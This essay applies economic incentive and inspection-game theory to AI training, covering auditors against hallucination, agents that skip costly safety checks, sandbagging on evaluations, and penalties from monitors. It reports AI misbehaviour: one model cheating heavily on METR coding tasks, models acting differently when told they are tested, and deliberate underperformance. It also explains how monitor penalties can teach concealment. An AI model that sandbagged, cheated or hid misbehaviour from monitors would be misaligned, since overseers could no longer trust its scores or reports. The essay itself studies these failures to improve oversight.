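Agarwal and colleagues start from Gary Becker's 1968 account of crime, in which an offender weighs the gain from an offence against the chance and severity of punishment. They jointly train a solver, which answers questions, and an auditor, which chooses which answers get a thorough check. The solver can give a sound answer or a misleading one, such as a persuasive guess. Training on human feedback can favour misleading answers because it pushes models towards plausible answers over admissions of doubt.

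Suppose the solver receives a reward of −1 if an audit exposes a misleading answer and 1 otherwise. The rest of training adds 0.5 to the reward for a misleading answer. If the auditor checks a share *p* of answers, the average reward is 1 for a sound answer and 1.5 − 2*p* for a misleading one. The difference, 2*p* − 0.5, is the solver's deterrence margin. Training favours sound answers only if this margin is positive, so the auditor must check more than 25% of answers.

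The auditor gets a reward of 1 for exposing a misleading answer, loses 0.1 for every audit, and loses another 0.2 if the answer was sound. If a share *s* of answers is sound, the average reward from an audit is 0.9 − 1.2*s*, which is positive only when fewer than 75% of answers are sound.

Both margins are zero at the game's only equilibrium:

- audit rate = Ω/*G*, where Ω is the extra reward for misleading answers and *G* is the gap between the solver's rewards for passing and for getting caught
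- share of sound answers = (*K* − *c*)/(*K* + *f*), where *K* is the reward for a catch, *c* the cost of an audit and *f* the charge for auditing a sound answer

With these numbers, the auditor checks 25% of answers and 75% of answers are sound. Doubling the gap to 4 halves the audit rate but leaves the share of sound answers at 75%, as heavier fines did in the inspection game. Raising the reward for a catch to *K* = 10 increases that share to about 97%. A regulator may have little control over how much its inspectors gain from a catch, but a developer can set this reward freely.

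However, training doesn't reliably settle at the equilibrium. Suppose 90% of answers have become sound. An audit now loses 0.18 on average, so training makes audits rarer. Once the audit rate falls below 25%, misleading answers get more reward than sound ones and become more common. When fewer than 75% of answers are sound, audits become worthwhile again and the cycle can restart.

Ideally, the developer would get only sound answers and need no audits, but this is never an equilibrium if misleading answers bring any extra reward. Agarwal and colleagues therefore suggest changing the rewards as the models drift. Because they adjust gradually, a developer that changes the rewards in time may be able to keep the models near a point that fixed rewards could not maintain.

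### Adjusting the rewards during training

One experiment tested this on programming problems, with Qwen2.5-Coder, a 7-billion-parameter model, as both solver and auditor. The solver writes a program or declines. The auditor then either stays silent or writes one test that the program should fail if it has a bug. A set of known tests determines whether the program is correct.

An outer loop chooses the rewards over 80 rounds. In each round, a controller picks one of eight reward profiles, trains the solver for 75 steps and then the auditor for 75 steps, and tests the pair on other problems. It scores the results by a fixed table of what the developer is assumed to value: 1 for a correct program with no false alarm, 0.5 for a bug that the auditor catches, 0.1 for declining, −0.3 for a false alarm and −1 for a bug that the auditor misses. The controller is more likely to pick profiles that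 did well recently, but it keeps trying the others.

Agarwal and colleagues count a wrong program that the solver submits instead of declining as a hallucination. The rates on held-out problems were:

| Training | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| None | 61.9% |
| Solver alone, rewarded for correct programs | 62.2% |
| Solver and auditor, fixed rewards of 0 or 1 | 60.8% |
| Solver and auditor, fixed default profile | 59.8% |
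| Solver and auditor, adjusted rewards | 28.6% |

The last figure is 52% below the best fixed alternative. On 400 problems from LiveCodeBench, a separate set of programming-contest questions, the rate was 56.8%, which is 32% lower than the 84.0% with fixed rewards of 0 or 1.

The fixed default profile failed as the theory predicts. It rewarded the auditor for catching bugs and penalized it for false alarms and malformed tests, but not for staying silent. As correct programs became more common, the auditor almost stopped checking, and in round 46 it stayed silent 99.7% of the time.

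Most of the improvement seems to come from declining the right problems. When the researchers forced the trained solver to attempt every LiveCodeBench problem, it failed 85% of them, about as many as the untrained model. But it failed 99% of the problems it would have declined, so it was declining the hard ones. Training a solver without an auditor and rewarding it for declining is much less selective. With a reward of 0.1, such a solver declined 97.5% of the held-out problems.

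The results depend on the chosen values. On LiveCodeBench, the adjusted rewards produced a lower total value than no training because the solver declined so often. The value table gives 0.5 to a wrong program that the auditor catches and only 0.1 to an honest refusal, so a wrong answer is better than declining whenever the auditor catches more than 73% of bugs. Few developers would accept that ranking outside a test environment.

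It's also unclear how much the controller learned. It chose each profile between 8 and 11 times in 80 rounds, and its final estimates of their values were almost equal. Perhaps switching profiles at random would have worked as well, but none of the main comparisons tested this. Each method had only one training run, with a model far smaller than the leading ones.

### When answers are hard to check

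Programming problems come with tests, but most safety questions need a judge, such as a person or another AI system, and judges make mistakes. Suppose the judge condemns 60% of misleading answers and 10% of sound ones, the same rates as the audit in the running example. Suppose also that the solver's answers turn out the opposite of what training steered it towards 10% of the time. The deterrence margin becomes

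*p* × (1 − 2 × 0.1) × (0.6 − 0.1) × 2 − 0.5,

so the auditor has to send 62.5% of answers to the judge instead of 25%.

A larger reward for catches can keep the auditor working, but partly by rewarding false alarms. Even if the solver always aimed for sound answers, the judge would condemn 15% of them, and three-fifths of those verdicts would be wrong. If the auditor earns more than 1.8 for each condemned answer, it does best to audit everything, and the developer pays for much unnecessary judging.

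Agarwal and colleagues propose an arrangement for such tasks that requires less judging. The auditor flags suspicious answers, and the judge reviews all of these plus a random sample of the rest. Neither the auditor nor the answering model can tell which unflagged answers the judge will see. If the judge rejects an unflagged answer, both models lose reward, so the auditor gains nothing by failing to flag a bad answer.

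Suppose the auditor flags half of the misleading answers and 10% of the sound ones, and the judge reviews all flagged answers plus 20% of the rest. The judge then reviews 60% of misleading answers and 28% of sound ones, which is just enough to deter misleading answers at the same rewards. If nine answers in ten are sound, the judge reviews about 31% of all answers, half of the 62.5% that random review would have to cover if the auditor flagged nothing.

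The developer shouldn't record answers as correct if the judge never saw them. To estimate overall quality, the developer has to give each unflagged answer in the 20% sample a weight of five, because it also represents four others that nobody checked.

### Models that skip a costly check

A model may also have to do work that mainly benefits another model. Dane Malenfant's *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* describes a game in which two AI agents each choose among several options, one of which is unsafe. Only the other agent can find out which one, by paying for a query and giving up a reward of 0.35 for its own work, and it can then post a warning.

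In one experiment, a scripted partner always does its part, so a query guarantees team success, which is worth 1 in total. With a query penalty of 0.10, an agent loses 0.45 by querying, before counting its share of the team's reward, but the team gains. An agent that receives less than 45% of that reward therefore does better by not querying. The models were given the payoffs, so the experiment tests whether a model follows stated rewards, which may differ from what its training reinforced.

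Across nine query costs, three of the five models switched between querying and not querying close to the predicted point. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never queried when its private gain was 0.05 below break-even, queried 69% of the time at break-even, and always queried when the gain was 0.05 above. Anthropic's Fable 5 queried in 98% of the decisions where querying lowered its reward, although it answered every question about the payoffs correctly. In some of its written explanations, it acknowledged the loss and gave priority to the other agent's safety.

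When Fable had to play the whole game itself, its query rate was 56% when queries were free and zero when they cost 0.40, and the team never succeeded. A developer that had seen only the scripted test would have expected much more cooperation.

Rewarding the team's result can also eliminate queries almost entirely. Malenfant used a program that repeatedly rewrites a model's instructions to raise its score. The new instructions raised the success rate of Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 from 22% to 100% and cut its query rate from 51% to 0.3%. They told the model to treat the option with the highest visible value as unsafe and take the next best. This worked because the game's designer had placed the danger in the highest-value option. Success fell to 12.5% when Malenfant broke this pattern and to zero when he reversed it.

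The enforceability condition implies that no reward for success alone could have preserved the query in the original game, because guessing produced the same results with less effort. The developer needs evidence that distinguishes querying from guessing. Malenfant's remedy, CREDIT, trains on groups of four games that look identical but hide the danger in different places, so no fixed guess can win all four. It replays each game with and without the query, and credits the query only if it improves on the best alternative in all four.

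With CREDIT, Muse queried every time and succeeded in every version of the game, including those where the pattern was broken or reversed. The smaller OLMo-7B queried almost every time but succeeded in only 42–54% of games, partly because it often failed to pass on or use what it had learned. CREDIT also requires a designer who knows where the danger is and can replay the game, which is possible in a simulation but rarely in real work.

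### Tests that change what they measure

Evaluations can create incentives even when the developer intends them only as measurements. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (Tian, 2026) gives an example with a perfectly accurate test, on which a model can score below its true capability but not above it. Scoring *h* points below its capability lowers the model's payoff by *h*²/2. A higher score makes the developer more cautious, so each additional point lowers the chance of deployment by *ν*. The score counts towards the decision with probability *ω*. The model behaves as if deployment were worth *B*, and it discounts later rewards by *δ*.

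Holding back slightly more loses the model *h* per unit and gains it *δBων*, so it holds back by *δBων*, or scores zero if its capability is lower than that. For example, let its capability be 0.9, with *δ* = 0.9, *B* = 1 and *ν* = 0.5. With an equally precise test in each case, the model scores 0.45 if the score always counts (*ω* = 1), 0.81 if it counts one time in five (*ω* = 0.2), and 0.9 if it never counts (*ω* = 0).

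A developer that knew how strongly the model's behaviour responded to deployment could add the missing 0.45 back, except for models with capabilities below 0.45, which all score zero. But it would rarely know this. A more useful fact is that a high score shows the capability exists, whereas a low score may reflect either weakness or deliberate underperformance (often called sandbagging). Applying the same safeguards whatever the score would remove the model's reason to hold back, though weaker models would then have safeguards they don't need.

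Tian's result is theoretical, and current models may not respond to future deployment at all, but there is evidence that some respond to being tested. *HarvestBench* (2026) describes a harvesting game in which models can pay to avoid killing animals. Without any hint of a test, Anthropic's Sonnet 5 killed 19% of the animals. When told that this was an evaluation, it killed 10%. Telling Haiku 4.5 the same thing made no significant difference. When the models were also told that the treatment of animals would affect the score, both killed fewer than 1%.

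Knowing what a test measured therefore mattered more than knowing about the test, so a model that correctly guesses a test's purpose may look far safer than it is.

### Cheating on a capability test

In June 2026, METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. The test had over 100 coding tasks, which take people anywhere from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same software. Cheating here includes breaking a task's rules or exploiting a loophole in it. The result depended on how METR counted those attempts, as R&D World reported:

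| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours |

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The choice of rule also affects comparisons. An estimate of 11.3 hours puts Sol about level with Claude Opus 4.6, while an estimate of 270 hours would mean it could do nearly seven weeks of full-time human work.

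No rule for scoring cheating settles how well a model can do the tasks honestly. Suppose a model attempts a task ten times, with five honest successes, three cheating attempts and two honest failures. Its success rate is 50%, 71% or 80%, depending on whether the tester counts the cheating attempts as failures, discards them or counts them as successes. Cheating doesn't show whether the model could have done the task honestly, so counting it as either a success or a failure could be wrong. Discarding the attempts assumes that the model would have done as well on those tasks as on the others. In Sol's case, it also removed data on several of the longest tasks, which is why the interval became so wide.

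All three estimates depend on METR recognising the cheating. If Sol had concealed its cheating better, METR would have counted more of it as success and reported a longer time horizon under its usual rule. OpenAI gave METR access to Sol's raw reasoning, the kind of evidence that had exposed cheating by GPT-5. A developer can make that evidence less reliable during training.

### Training against the monitor

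A developer that has a monitor for bad behaviour can use its alarms to learn how the model behaves or to penalise the model during training. Penalties may reduce the bad behaviour, but they may also make the monitor less able to detect it.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 20% of tasks, and the monitor flags 60% of those tasks and 10% of the others, so it flags 20% of all tasks. After training with penalties, the monitor flags only 15%. This would happen if the model now misbehaved in half as many tasks, or if it misbehaved as often as before but in ways that the monitor caught only 35% of the time. The developer can't tell from the drop in alarms which has happened. In the second case, each alarm is also weaker evidence of misbehavior, because its likelihood ratio has fallen from 6 to 3.5.

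A model's written reasoning is especially vulnerable, since training can change what the model writes without changing what it does. OpenAI says it keeps reasoning text away from the automated graders that set training rewards, so that the text stays useful for monitoring. This gives up a training signal that might have prevented some bad behaviour. It also protects the reasoning only partly, because the same weights produce the reasoning and the answers, so rewarding the answers may still change the reasoning.

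A developer could keep a second monitor out of training and compare its alarms with the first monitor's. If the penalties had really halved misbehaviour, the second monitor's alarms should fall too. But if the developer restarted training whenever the second monitor raised an alarm, it would gradually select models whose misbehaviour both monitors missed.

A developer can also keep retraining the monitor, as Agarwal and colleagues did with their auditor. They later paired solvers and auditors from different rounds. The auditors improved quickly at first, and the average result peaked with the auditor from round 22. Further training brought no steady gain, and the best single pair was the final solver with the round-22 auditor. Developers should therefore save old versions of a monitor, since the latest may not be the best.

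### How models differ from companies

Some of the difficulties in regulating companies are smaller with models. A developer can run 10,000 copies of a model on the same task and estimate its rate of misbehaviour to within about one percentage point. A regulator can't repeat a test on a company in this way, so it has to guess many of the probabilities used to set a fine. However, copies of a model share weaknesses, so a fault in one is likely to be present in all of them. An auditor built from the same model as the solver may overlook the same mistakes. In the coding experiments, a smaller auditor with 3 billion parameters also worked.

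A developer can also save a model and, as CREDIT does, replay one of its decisions with a different choice to see what difference the choice made, which a court cannot do with a company. But a model that keeps no memory between tasks has no reputation to lose, so the threat of losing cooperation later may have little effect on it unless training has made its behaviour sensitive to future consequences.

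Future opportunities could replace rewards for current work in models that do respond to those opportunities. In another of Tian's examples, two agents compete for one deployment, and each extra unit of performance raises an agent's chance of winning by *μ*. Each agent then performs at a level of *δBμ* without any reward for current work. With *μ* = 0.5 and the earlier values, this is 0.45. A developer may not want to encourage this sensitivity to deployment, because it also produced 0.45 of sandbagging in the evaluation example.

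A model's lack of wealth doesn't limit the size of a training penalty, because the penalty isn't a payment. But a larger penalty doesn't always deter more. The coding experiments compared eight answers to each problem and normalised their rewards within the group. If a group contains only answers that pass and answers that the auditor catches, a penalty of 100 has the same effect after normalisation as a penalty of 1. The spacing between rewards matters only when a group contains at least three kinds of outcome, such as passing, failing and declining.

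A penalty also can't act on behaviour that doesn't appear in training. If a model misbehaves once in a thousand answers, fewer than 1% of groups of eight answers will contain an example. Rare misconduct is hard to punish in companies too, but the threat of a fine can deter it even if nobody has ever paid one. A model in training can learn from the threat of a penalty only if its behaviour already responds to penalties it has never received.

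A developer can examine a model's weights and internal activity, while nobody can inspect a manager's thoughts. These readings could reveal behaviour that the model's text hides, but training against them risks the same loss of information as training against any other monitor. They also don't make the model transparent. According to *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, the designer may not know which actions a model can carry out or what it knows about the world. A developer that can't tell what a model would do with a tool can still withhold the tool, and Tian treats such permissions as a means of control separate from the model's capabilities.
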